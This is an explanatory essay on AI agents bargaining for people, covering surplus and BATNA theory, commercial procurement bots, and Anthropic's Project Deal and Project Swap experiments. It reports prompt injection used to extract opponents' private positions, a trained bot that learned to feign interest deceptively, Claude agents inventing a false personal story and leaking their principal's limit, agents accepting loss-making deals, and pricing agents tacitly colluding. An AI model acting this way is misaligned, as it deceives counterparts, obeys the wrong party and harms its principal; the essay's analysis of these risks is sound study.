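# Negotiation between AI agents on behalf of people: delegated bargaining, manipulation and fairness

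## What it means to let AI agents bargain for people

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers for a person or a firm. For a long time, such software could handle only offers entered as numbers in set fields. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text, removed that restriction. People and firms have begun to let agents built on these models haggle by message over second-hand goods, software licences and supply contracts.

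"Agent" here means an AI system that negotiates for a person or firm, called the principal. A person who does the same job, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, is called a human agent. The counterpart is the person or AI agent on the other side of the negotiation.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economists' account of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the familiar reasons to delegate: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal would rather stay anonymous. They suspect it will matter more that cheap agents make it worth negotiating where nobody would have bothered before. Whether the principal ends up better off, and at whose expense, is a harder question that takes some bargaining theory to answer.

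### Creating value and claiming it

A seller will accept no less than $50 for a desk, and a buyer will pay no more than $80. Each limit is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. The $30 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the sale. At $65, each side gains $15; at $75, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5. The price determines how the two sides divide the surplus but doesn't change its size.

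The buyer and seller can also bargain over delivery. Getting the desk tomorrow instead of next week is worth $20 to the buyer, and the faster van costs the seller $5. Including fast delivery therefore raises the surplus by $15, to $45.

| Deal | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65, ordinary delivery | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| $75, ordinary delivery | $25 | $5 | $30 |
| $75, fast delivery | $20 | $25 | $45 |
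| $90, fast delivery | $35 | $10 | $45 |

The two sides create value by agreeing on the fast van and claim it by pushing the price up or down. If a seller who has already secured $75 adds fast delivery for free, the total surplus rises by $15 but he loses $5, so a larger surplus does not show who gained. Both sides do better at $90 with the fast van than at $75 without it. But to find that deal, someone has to reveal that speed matters, and a seller who learns that the buyer would pay $20 extra for fast delivery can charge $19 for it.

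The limits depend on what each side would do without a deal. Negotiation textbooks call this fallback the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose the buyer stops at $80 because another shop sells the same desk, with ordinary delivery, at that price. If that shop cuts its price to $60, the buyer's limit falls to $60, even though the desk is just as useful as before. If a second customer offers the seller $70, the seller's limit rises to $70. If both happen, no price for the desk alone suits both sides, and the right result is no deal. An agent that signs anyway has failed its principal, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of skill.

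Neither side knows the other's limit, so each spends much of the negotiation trying to guess or shift the other's limit and hide its own. Some of this is hard bargaining, or open pressure for a larger share, as when the seller asks $95, turns down two offers and starts to leave. Deception creates a false belief in the counterpart, as when the seller invents a rival customer offering $75. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the counterpart's reasoning instead of offering reasons. A seller can manipulate without lying, for example by playing on a nervous buyer's fear of missing out while offering no new facts.

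### From a wish to a binding deal

A delegated negotiation starts with the principal saying what he or she wants, which people do imperfectly. Shahidi and colleagues use the term "articulation limits" for people's inability to state a preference for every case that might come up. They compare selling a house, where the owner mostly trades price against speed, with buying one, where commute, schools, layout, neighbourhood and resale value all matter. A small error in reporting preferences can spread further when there are more factors. For example, a desk buyer who types only that the price must stay under $80, without mentioning delivery, loses $15 of surplus unless the agent asks about it.

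The wishes then become a written prompt, which the agent receives before the first message. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, treat this prompt as the agent's mandate, which covers what the principal has authorised the agent to offer, accept and disclose. A short prompt can easily set a price without restricting disclosure, which leaves the agent free to tell the seller about the $80. The agent may also misread the instructions. It could treat "around $60" as a ceiling and lose the desk at $66, or as an opening bid, which invites the seller to counter well above it. These errors also include the model simply making things up, according to Shahidi and colleagues.

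Next the agents exchange messages, often with nobody watching. An agent can reveal its principal's limit, believe the claim about the rival customer, concede just to end the conversation, or argue over the price without ever mentioning the van. It also has to judge when to consult its principal. Checking every offer saves nobody any time, but an agent that never checks may trade away something its principal cared about and forgot to mention.

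Agents can also fail when closing a deal. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) checked whether two agents had privately settled on the same terms and whether both had declared an agreement in the required words. Two copies of Claude 2, a model from 2023, reached matching terms in 61% of games but properly closed the deal in only 26%. Agents make a more costly mistake when they accept a deal they should refuse. In the simulated supply contracts of Liang and Xu, the weakest group of models accepted terms that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. An automatic profit check before signing would catch such contracts.

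Once an agent has agreed to a deal, the principal has to live with the result. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article, says that AI negotiators now conclude real supplier contracts with binding terms. That may well be true when the agent stayed within its authority. Whether a principal must honour a deal that the agent had no authority to make is a question of contract and agency law, for which a trade-press article is not an adequate source.

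### What language models change

The problems described so far could also arise with a careless human agent, but some could not. The strangest of these is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a message as an instruction from its own principal. If a seller's letter orders the buyer's lawyer to reveal the client's limit, the lawyer knows who wrote the letter and ignores the order. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the counterpart's messages as parts of one stream of text. Markers show which part is which, but only training keeps the model from obeying the wrong one. PYMNTS describes an entry in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used prompt injection to extract opponents' private negotiating positions. This tactic works by taking over the other side's agent, so it requires neither false claims about the goods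 nor stubbornness over the price.

One model may also represent both sides. In Project Deal, a marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran for its own staff, versions of Claude acted for both buyers and sellers. Two copies of a model don't automatically have access to each other's confidential information, since each has its own instructions and conversation, but they do tend to behave alike. If the model tends to split differences or believe claims about rival offers, it will tend to do so for both buyer and seller. If a buyer can rent the model the seller uses, the buyer can also practise against a copy of it, which is impossible with a human negotiator, and try one opening after another until something makes it concede.

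An AI agent can repeat a good tactic far more often than a person, who uses it a few times a week and tires of it. The winner of the MIT competition prepared in the same methodical way before each of nearly 400 negotiations, and Pactum, in *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026), claims that its software for corporate buyers can run up to 10,000 at once. Liang and Xu point out that mistakes multiply at the same rate. An instruction that gives away $5 too much per sale costs $50,000 over 10,000 sales. Likewise, a prompt that makes an AI agent lie about a rival offer harms everyone the agent talks to, not just the one counterpart a human agent's lie would harm.

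### From trained bots to general models

An early AI negotiator learned to deceive by training for points, though nobody had programmed it to. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), researchers paid people online to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each player had private values for the items, worth 10 points in all, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. A neural network trained to imitate the 5,808 conversations compromised too readily. The researchers then had it practise against a fixed copy of itself, learning from its scores. They also had it draft ten candidates before each message, simulate five endings for each and send the most promising. This version beat the plain imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. It beat people by 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57.2% of those conversations ended in agreement, because people preferred zero points to giving in.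 The imitator had reached agreement with people 76.5% of the time and averaged 4.7 points, so the tougher version got a better share of fewer deals and scored no better overall. It had also learned to feign interest in items it didn't value. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to it. It demanded the books as well, then "conceded" them and kept both hats for a perfect 10, while the human partner accepted 6.

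Large language models made this special training unnecessary, since a general chat model can bargain from written instructions alone. Davidson and colleagues tested several early models in games such as a landlord and a tenant negotiating a lease. Some issues were distributive, like the price of the desk. Others were compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to discover it. In integrative games, the two sides cared about the issues to different degrees, so each could concede on what mattered less to it, as with the price and the van. The models did this badly. With two distributive issues to trade, the best model averaged 0.56 of its maximum payoff in agreed deals, compared with 0.5 for splitting every issue evenly. When two copies of GPT-4, the most capable model tested, negotiated compatible issues, they got 99% of the maximum in agreed deals but reached agreement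 in only 58% of games. Against other models in single-issue contests, GPT-4 took 46% of the payoff in agreed deals, while the older GPT-3.5 took 61%. GPT-4's figures rest on an average of about 15 runs, and all of these models have since been superseded. The leading models of 2026 miss far less of the available value, at least in simulated supply contracts.

### What firms use today

Commercial use has gone furthest in purchasing, in deals with minor suppliers that people had mostly neglected. A large company negotiates seriously with its major suppliers, which typically make up a fifth of its suppliers and four fifths of its spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The rest, known as the "long tail", get standard terms. Pactum built its business on automating negotiations with these suppliers, and its best-known customer is the retailer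 Walmart. Its co-founder told Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in inefficient tail contracts, and that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal the software negotiated.

The systems at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk that MIT Sloan Management Review described in 2023 were much more constrained than two language models negotiating freely with each other. Buyers decided in advance which trade-offs they would accept, such as a discount in exchange for earlier payment. The chatbot then presented the alternatives to a person representing the supplier. Its outcomes were deterministic, so it could not agree to terms that nobody had approved. That design prevents many of the failures described above, including most of what a hostile message could achieve. Good results with such chatbots are therefore weak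 evidence about agents that write freely, and weaker still about agents that negotiate with other agents.

Most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Walmart's average savings of 7% to 10% are the company's own figure, as are Maersk's 7% to 8%, which cover electronic auctions as well as chatbots. The event organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain reports that the chatbot in a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Those numbers come from a *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by a Walmart vice president. Pactum states that 85% of Walmart's suppliers would rather negotiate with a bot than with a human, while Pactum's *Capture savings* gives 82% for a campaign on payment terms. Either figure may be accurate for the suppliers it covers. But many of them had never had the chance to negotiate with Walmart, so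 they may favour the bot because they were used to receiving a form letter.

Newer products let the agent do more on its own. The software-purchasing firm Vertice (2026) launched an agent in September that runs a negotiation from start to finish or lets staff review each round, and claims average savings of 18% across more than 4,000 negotiations. That average is hard to interpret without knowing what customers would otherwise have paid, since 18% off an inflated first quote may be no saving. Liang and Xu list other vendors whose procurement systems serve large buyers such as Boeing and BP, and a bargaining agent for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Using agents on both sides is a more recent ambition. In November 2023, OODA Loop reported a claim by the British legal-software firm Luminance that its system had negotiated a contract with another AI without human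 involvement, but this was a company's demonstration of its own product.

Firms seem to widen an agent's mandate step by step. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, said in an October 2026 interview with an investor at the venture firm a16z that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. According to 鲍's Chinese-language account, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, staff first approve each round, on deals of $10,000 or $20,000, and customers later extend the agent's authority to purchases in the hundreds of thousands. Keil also argued that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on small contracts, because the alternative is not to negotiate at all. That understates the risk, because a firm that doesn't negotiate gets the supplier's quoted terms, and an agent with a loose mandate can agree to worse ones, as the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's simulations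 show.

The independent evidence is thinner and comes from simulations. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators, all of whom played suppliers bargaining with a buyer built on ChatGPT. A Dutch purchasing association paid for part of the work. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when it was set to compete than when it was set to collaborate. But suppliers facing the competitive chatbot used more insistent and intimidating language themselves, trusted it less, were less satisfied with the agreement and were less willing to deal with it again. The experiments did not compare the chatbot with a human buyer, so they cannot confirm the savings that vendors advertise. They do suggest that competitive bargaining can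 harm the relationship with a supplier, which a savings figure leaves out and which matters to a firm that needs the same supplier next year.

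## Project Deal, where stronger agents got better prices

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. In part of the experiment, some employees unknowingly had a weaker version of Claude than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) therefore offers evidence on whether a better agent gets its principal a better price, and whether a principal with a worse agent can tell.

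### One market, run four times

Sixty-nine people from the San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into written instructions for that person's agent. Everyone got $100 to trade with. Afterwards, the company paid each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent on purchases.

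The agents traded on Slack, the office messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and on its turn an agent could advertise something, make an offer or close a deal, in its own words. Agents could not ask their principals anything, and principals could not step in, even during a bidding war. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

Four copies of this market ran at the same time, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Anthropic randomly assigned the models separately for each mixed market, so one person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. People learned which market it was after answering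 a survey about all four, and then brought in the goods their agents had sold there.

Agents in the real market closed 186 deals from more than 500 listings, for a total of just over $4,000. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* mistakenly gives 186 as the total for all four markets, which produced 782 deals. The median price across the four was $12 and the average was $20.05. The real market had no Haiku agents, so nobody lost money by having one. Haiku's disadvantage appeared only in the mixed markets, where agents agreed on prices but no goods changed hands.

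### What the same item fetched

Anthropic could compare the prices of the same item when its seller had Opus and when she had Haiku. Comparing the average Opus sale with the average Haiku sale would be misleading, because one person may be selling a keyboard and another a box of paperbacks. Suppose a lamp sells for $20 when its owner has Opus and $16 when she has Haiku. The lamp, its owner, her minimum price and the colleagues who might want it are the same in both markets. A random draw decided which model she had, so Opus did not systematically go to people with better items. One pair of prices is weak evidence, since the same agent might do better or worse on another try. Over many items, this random variation should roughly average out and leave the effect of the model.

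Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in ninety experiments (p = 0.011). A few expensive items probably account for much of the gap. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. If the ruby is one of the 44 items, leaving it out lowers the average gap to about $3.

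Anthropic's other example is a broken folding bike, which Haiku sold for $38 and Opus for $65, to the same buyer. That $27 gap is about seven times the average, so it isn't typical of what a better agent gains. In the $65 sale, both agents ran on Opus. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent began by saying it had up to $100 to spend, which few human buyers would have done. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway.

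The buyer's model also affected prices, so a Haiku seller who met an Opus buyer had two disadvantages. To separate the two effects, Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 deals, estimating a typical price for each item and how much that price changed when the seller or the buyer had Opus. An Opus seller got $2.68 more (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015), each about a fifth of the median price. These estimates are rough, since a p-value of 0.030 implies that the seller's true advantage could plausibly be anything from about 30 cents to $5.

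The price rises by $2.68 when the seller switches from Haiku to Opus and falls by $2.45 when the buyer does, so if both switch, it ends up only 23 cents higher. On price, a better agent helps its principal only at the counterpart's expense. Each side therefore has a reason to upgrade, even though neither gains much if both do.

Only completed deals have prices, which weakens the comparison of the same item's prices under Opus and Haiku. If Haiku failed to sell a lamp, the lamp has no Haiku price and drops out. Haiku may have sold items mainly when a keen buyer happened to appear, in which case its recorded prices are higher than it would usually get and the real gap is wider. Anthropic raises the opposite possibility, that Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, in which case the figures would overstate the effect. The ruby fits that account, since competition between buyers drove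 up the Opus price. Whether the extra money came from better searching or better haggling matters for any claim about negotiating skill, though a principal may not care.

The blogger dgallitelli, who worked through Anthropic's technical appendix, gives the average price for each pairing of agents. The figures must cover only the mixed markets, because the real market alone had more Opus-to-Opus deals than the first row contains.

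| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

dgallitelli infers that Opus sellers were exploiting Haiku buyers, who paid 30% more than Opus buyers did. But these averages cover different goods. For the same item, the regression puts the cost of buying through Haiku at $2.45, less than half the $5.55 difference in the table. Haiku sellers who faced Opus buyers were in the weakest position of all, and yet they averaged slightly more than Opus sellers did against Opus buyers. Most likely they had more expensive things to sell.

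Opus users also closed more deals. If the draws split people evenly, the table implies about six deals per person with Opus and a little over four with Haiku in each mixed market. Anthropic compared the same people with and without Opus and estimated a difference of 2.07 deals (p = 0.001). The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was an estimated 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but the p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

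Opus agents may have closed more deals because they created value by finding trades that weaker agents miss, or because they got to items such as the bike before Haiku agents could. The totals don't show which. The two mixed markets averaged 182 deals each (364 in total), compared with 186 in the real market and, by subtraction, 232 in the other all-Opus market. The two all-Opus markets had the same models and the same people but differed by 46 deals, so the lower total in the mixed markets may just be chance.

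### Whether the weaker side noticed

The press repeated the claim that people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* put it in the headline. The survey is consistent with this claim but supports it less strongly than the headline suggests.

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. A 7 on this scale was as bad as a 1, though Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* read the average of 4 as a sign that the agents struggled to get good deals. The near-identical averages suggest that people did not see Haiku's deals as lopsided overall. But the averages could match even if Haiku's users thought their deals were less fair. If the two ends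 of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who sold too cheaply might answer 3 and one who paid too much might answer 5, which would average to 4.

Even a perfect fairness scale would not measure whether people noticed they got a worse price. If the desk's seller would accept no less than $50 and its buyer would pay no more than $80, both could reasonably call either $62 or $65 fair, even though the seller gets $3 less at $62.

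Satisfaction ratings were slightly higher for Opus, by 0.217 points on a seven-point scale. This difference could easily be noise (p = 0.378), but the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be more than half a point.

The ranking question came closest to testing whether people preferred the results Opus got them. Participants saw what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 61 people who reached this question, 28 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus result and eleven preferred their Haiku result. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time (p = 0.345), so the ranking does not establish that people preferred Opus.

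The result doesn't establish that they were indifferent either. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if two thirds of all such users preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would fall short of 20 more often than not. The 61% who preferred Opus in this sample is about what one would see if some people noticed the difference and many didn't. The rankings also reflect both prices and goods, so someone who badly wanted a bike would sensibly choose the market in which he got one over the market in which he saved $5 on books.

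Anthropic's worry about hidden losses is reasonable regardless of the survey. Participants in Project Deal saw four versions of their own trading side by side, but a customer of a commercial agent sees only one price. Without a comparison, a loss of $2.50 on a $12 purchase is hard to spot. dgallitelli goes further and argues that people who haggle with each other can generally sense when someone is outmanoeuvring them, whereas people who delegate cannot. Project Deal provides no evidence for that contrast, because nobody haggled in person. The blog's advice to check the prices that different models obtain is still sound, because satisfaction surveys may miss the gap.

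### Tough instructions and high asking prices

An employee called Brian told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Another, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Claude read and sorted all the interviews, and according to dgallitelli, about 41% of participants had given aggressive instructions.

Those instructions made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the asking price and the seller's minimum the agent had kept, the advantage shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was also not a statistically significant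 difference (p = 0.778).

dgallitelli concludes that prompting is a placebo, which is too strong. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, and those who choose to be aggressive may differ in what they own or how keen they are to sell it. The adjustment for asking prices also removes part of what a tough seller does. Someone who asks $26 more may have better goods, or may simply be bargaining hard in the most ordinary way, and the asking price was itself something the principal told the agent. So the result is mainly evidence that a tough tone adds little once the asking price is set.

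Anthropic acknowledges some tension between Project Deal and a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. But Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up in which staff exchanged books, again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Mark's instructions also raise a problem with Anthropic's claim that Opus's results were "objectively better". He wanted to help colleagues take up hobbies and to be seen as generous. If his agent sold a colleague something cheaply, it may have served him well, even though the sale would count as a failure in a regression on prices.

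### What the agents didn't know and what they made up

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had inferred his taste so accurately from a short interview. But snowboard owners usually have little use for a second one, and the agent had no way to ask him whether he wanted it. Opus was the stronger negotiator by every price measure, but asking that question would have been worth more here than a few dollars off.

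Other agents gave away information that a careful negotiator would keep private. An employee named Mikaela had told her agent to buy itself a present for less than $5. It offered $3 for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. It still got them for $3, according to dgallitelli. The seller's agent, also a Claude, expressed delight that the balls were going to another Claude and didn't press for more. A seller's agent told to maximise revenue would have had good reason to ask for $4.99.

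Some of what the agents said was false. When one employee offered a free day with her dog, an interested colleague's agent excused a slow reply with an invented story about moving into a new place and now owning a chair that started conversations. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human chatting online. Nobody had told the agent to lie, and it gained nothing from the story, whereas Lewis and colleagues' bot had learned to feign interest because doing so earned points. The day with the dog went ahead and the story did no harm, but a model that invents a house move to sound natural might just as easily invent a rival buyer. Anthropic cites these inventions as a reason for extra safeguards in real use.

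### Colleagues, small sums and one family of models

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet at the handover and using money from their employer. That probably made the people and their instructions gentler than in an ordinary market. It may also explain some of the enthusiasm for the service, which 46% said they would pay for. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. It expects companies to face different incentives, such as the temptation to design offers that appeal to AI agents instead of the people who will use the goods.

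The median price was $12, so few principals would have bothered to check their agent's work even if the rules had allowed it. A firm buying freight would check more carefully, but it would also lose more from a small, steady disadvantage repeated over thousands of purchases. Practical Ecommerce points out that most online sales have fixed prices, so an advantage in haggling matters mainly in settings such as eBay offers, wholesale buying and freight marketplaces.

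Anthropic also sells both models, and it designed, ran and analysed the experiment itself. According to dgallitelli, it did not register its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data. This matters less because, as Anthropic notes, Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the price advantage in 2025 from simulated bargaining.

The advantage also appears in models other than Claude. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models from several companies haggle with simulated suppliers and measured the share of the bargaining range each model kept. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, at 0.811, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 the least, at 0.596. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style. Almost all the completed negotiations ended in a deal, so the models differed mainly in the prices they got.

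Project Deal compared a company's leading model with its smallest, but training can also make a fairly small model a stronger negotiator. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a version of Qwen with 30 billion parameters by rewarding good results as a seller in simulated negotiations with several buyers. The model's share of the gain available to the seller rose from 0.186 to 0.770. It sold below cost in 7.5% of negotiations before training and in none afterwards, while some leading general models did so in as many as 38.3%. The tests closely resembled the training, so the model may do worse in unfamiliar markets. Even so, a principal who picks an agent by its size or general reputation could end up with the weaker negotiator.

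## Project Swap, where agents knew too little about their principals

In Project Deal, one agent bargained competently to buy its principal a second snowboard, which he probably didn't need. Prices don't show that kind of mistake, so in its follow-up, published in September 2026, Anthropic measured how well agents understood the people they worked for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each then sent a Claude agent to an open trading floor, where it could promote the book and negotiate swaps with the other participants' agents. Anthropic wanted everyone to end up with a book they would enjoy reading over the summer.

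Each person also ranked ten books by preference, and Anthropic scored the agents against those rankings. If it had used the agents' own idea of what their principals liked, an agent that misunderstood its principal would have received a perfect score for getting the wrong book. Commercial services can easily make this mistake, because they often have no other record of what the customer wanted.

### What 61% agreement means

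Ten books form 45 pairs, and an agent's ranking matches its principal's on a pair when both put the same book ahead. The agents' rankings matched on 61% of pairs, or about 27 out of 45, while guessing would match on 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

The agents had clearly learned something, but only a modest amount. An average of 61% over even fifty people would almost never come from guessing, although a single random ranking has about a one in four chance of matching 27 or more pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match, and matching 61% of pairs gives a tau of only 0.22.

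Guessing is also a weak baseline. If most people prefer the same few books, an agent could beat 50% by ranking the books by general popularity, without learning anything about its principal. The value of the chat is how much it improves on that ranking, and this may be less than 11 percentage points.

Suppose an agent agrees with its principal on 61% of pairs of books, its errors are random, and it always gets the book at the top of its list. By a rough calculation, that book will on average be about its principal's fourth favourite of the ten. A book chosen at random would average between fifth and sixth. Raising the agreement to 75% of pairs would bring the average to between second and third, even if the agent negotiated no better.

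People's rankings are an imperfect guide to what they will enjoy. Someone may rank a serious history first but get more pleasure from the thriller she ranked sixth. People may also rank the same books differently a week later, so even an excellent agent could not match every pair. Some of the 39% of mismatches may therefore reflect people's uncertainty about their own tastes. A ranking also omits how strongly someone prefers one book to another, so reversing two books she likes almost equally counts as much as reversing a favourite and one she would never open.

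### How a good negotiator makes a bad trade

Suppose a participant tells Claude that she loves spy novels but forgets to say she has already read the famous ones. Her agent has a cookbook and could trade it for either of two other books.

| Book | Her ranking | Her agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| History of the spice trade | 1 | 6 |
| Cookbook | 5 | 7 |
| Famous spy novel | 9 | 1 |

The agent trades the cookbook for the spy novel, which is six places higher in its ranking but four places lower in hers. It would also refuse to trade the novel for the history, her favourite. Better negotiating skills would make the outcome worse, since a less skilled agent might have failed to get the novel and left her with the cookbook, which she prefers.

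When people trade for themselves, economists usually take a voluntary swap as evidence that both sides gained. That inference is weaker when agents trade for principals they understand poorly. Suppose two agents swap books, each judging that its principal would prefer the other's book, and each judgement has a 61% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, both principals gain in about 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Agents could therefore agree to many swaps that leave people with a book they like less than the one they started with.

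Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a well-run market, because agents can rely on some comparisons more than others. With random errors and 61% agreement overall, an agent would be right about 78% of the time when comparing the top and bottom books on its list, but only about 55% of the time when comparing the top two. An agent that knew how uncertain it was could accept trades that looked like big improvements and skip those that looked like small ones, or ask its principal about them. One message asking whether she had read the spy novel would have prevented the bad trade in the example.

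### Poor information or poor trading

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals. The final results alone cannot support that conclusion, because a principal could end up with a disappointing book either way, whether the agent misunderstood what they wanted or failed to get the book it was trying for.

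Comparing the actual result with two hypothetical ones separates the effect of poor information from the effect of poor trading. The first is the best possible distribution of the books by people's own rankings, which might score 90 out of 100. The second is the distribution that would be best if the agents' rankings were correct, scored by people's real rankings. If it scored 65, poor information would account for the 25-point loss, because this hypothetical market has no trading failures. If the real market scored 60, poor trading would account for the other 5 points.

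Another way is to give the agents their principals' true rankings and run the market again. Any improvement shows how much the missing information had worsened the results. The two methods can give different answers because information and trading affect each other. Once agents know what their principals want, several may compete for the same popular book, and weaknesses in their trading that did little harm before may do more.

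If most of the loss comes from poor information, a longer interview or a few well-chosen questions should improve an agent more than training it to haggle. This may be less true for goods that people can describe precisely. A firm buying 10,000 boxes of printer paper can write down nearly everything it cares about, while few readers could do the same for a novel. The loss from poor information is therefore probably smaller in routine purchasing than in Project Swap, though a firm can also forget to mention something important, such as how much it would lose if a delivery came late.

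### Why the model mattered more than the instructions

Anthropic re-ran every Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Project Deal's results had suggested the same, but people chose their own instructions there, so differences between those people could have explained the result. Anthropic set the instructions itself in the re-runs, which rules out that explanation.

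Dozens of re-runs also average out most of the luck that made single markets in Project Deal hard to compare. But they add no new participants, so the results still depend on the tastes of one company's staff and what they happened to say in their chats.

What people tell their agents still matters, even though telling them to bargain hard may achieve little. An agent learns its principal's tastes from what that person says, and the lack of such information accounted for most of the market's shortfall. Telling an agent that you have already read the famous spy novels, for example, could change which book you take home. A stronger model may also help partly because it infers a person's tastes better from the same five-minute chat, even if it haggles no better.

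Instructions can matter more in other markets. Baronchelli's essay *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) describes a study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so, and small changes to harmless-looking wording in their instructions altered how far prices rose. Those agents repeatedly respond to each other's prices, so a slight change in behaviour can build up over time. There is much less opportunity for this in a book swap.

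### Has the principal agreed to be generous?

An agent's instructions can also determine how much weight it gives to other people. A ruthless agent tries to get the best book for its principal regardless of what happens to anyone else, while a cooperative one might also try to make sure that everyone gets a book. Cooperation fits the goal of Project Swap, but that goal applied to the whole market, and each agent represented only one person.

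Suppose an agent holds its principal's second choice, and her colleague is about to end up with his tenth. A trade would move her down two places to her fourth choice and move him up seven to his third. A ruthless agent would refuse the trade. A cooperative one might accept it, even though she may not have agreed to the sacrifice.

Baronchelli uses Thomas Hobbes's account of representation, in which the representative is an actor and the person represented is the author of what the actor does. When an actor with authority makes an agreement, "he bindeth thereby the author". On this view, an agent's agreement must fall within the authority its principal gave. If a principal told her agent to find her a good book, it is hard to see how that included permission to give up a better one for a colleague's benefit. Mark, the "not a haggler" of Project Deal, had plainly given such permission, so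 a ruthless agent would have exceeded the authority he gave it.

People who join an office book swap arguably accept some generosity as part of the event. They may also benefit from it. If all the agents are cooperative, each principal will sometimes give up a little and sometimes receive a lot, so someone who doesn't yet know whether she will give or receive could reasonably prefer that arrangement out of self-interest. This second argument fails for a person who knows she has brought the book everyone wants, since her agent will be asked to give more often than it receives. It also fails when only one agent is cooperative and the rest are ruthless, because that agent's principal makes all the sacrifices.

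Poor information makes generosity harder to justify. The agent's ranking may show her dropping two places when she is losing her favourite book, and the colleague's agent may be equally wrong about what he would gain. A sacrifice that looks worthwhile on both agents' rankings could leave both people worse off.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask, during the five-minute chat, whether its principal would take a slightly less appealing book so that a colleague could have one he liked. Without an answer, the company that supplies the agents has to choose a default, and if it supplies most of the market, that default becomes a rule for everyone. Baronchelli argues more broadly that people who authorise individual bargains have not authorised the terms that come to prevail across all of them. A company that makes its agents generous by default should at least tell customers, so that those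 who object can change the setting.

Ruthless bargaining seems to have little practical benefit in these office markets. Aggressive instructions had no detectable benefit in Project Deal, and in Project Swap instructions mattered less than the model. A principal who would feel bad about leaving a colleague with nothing may therefore lose little by telling their agent so. That reasoning does not apply to markets where counterparts set out to exploit generous agents.

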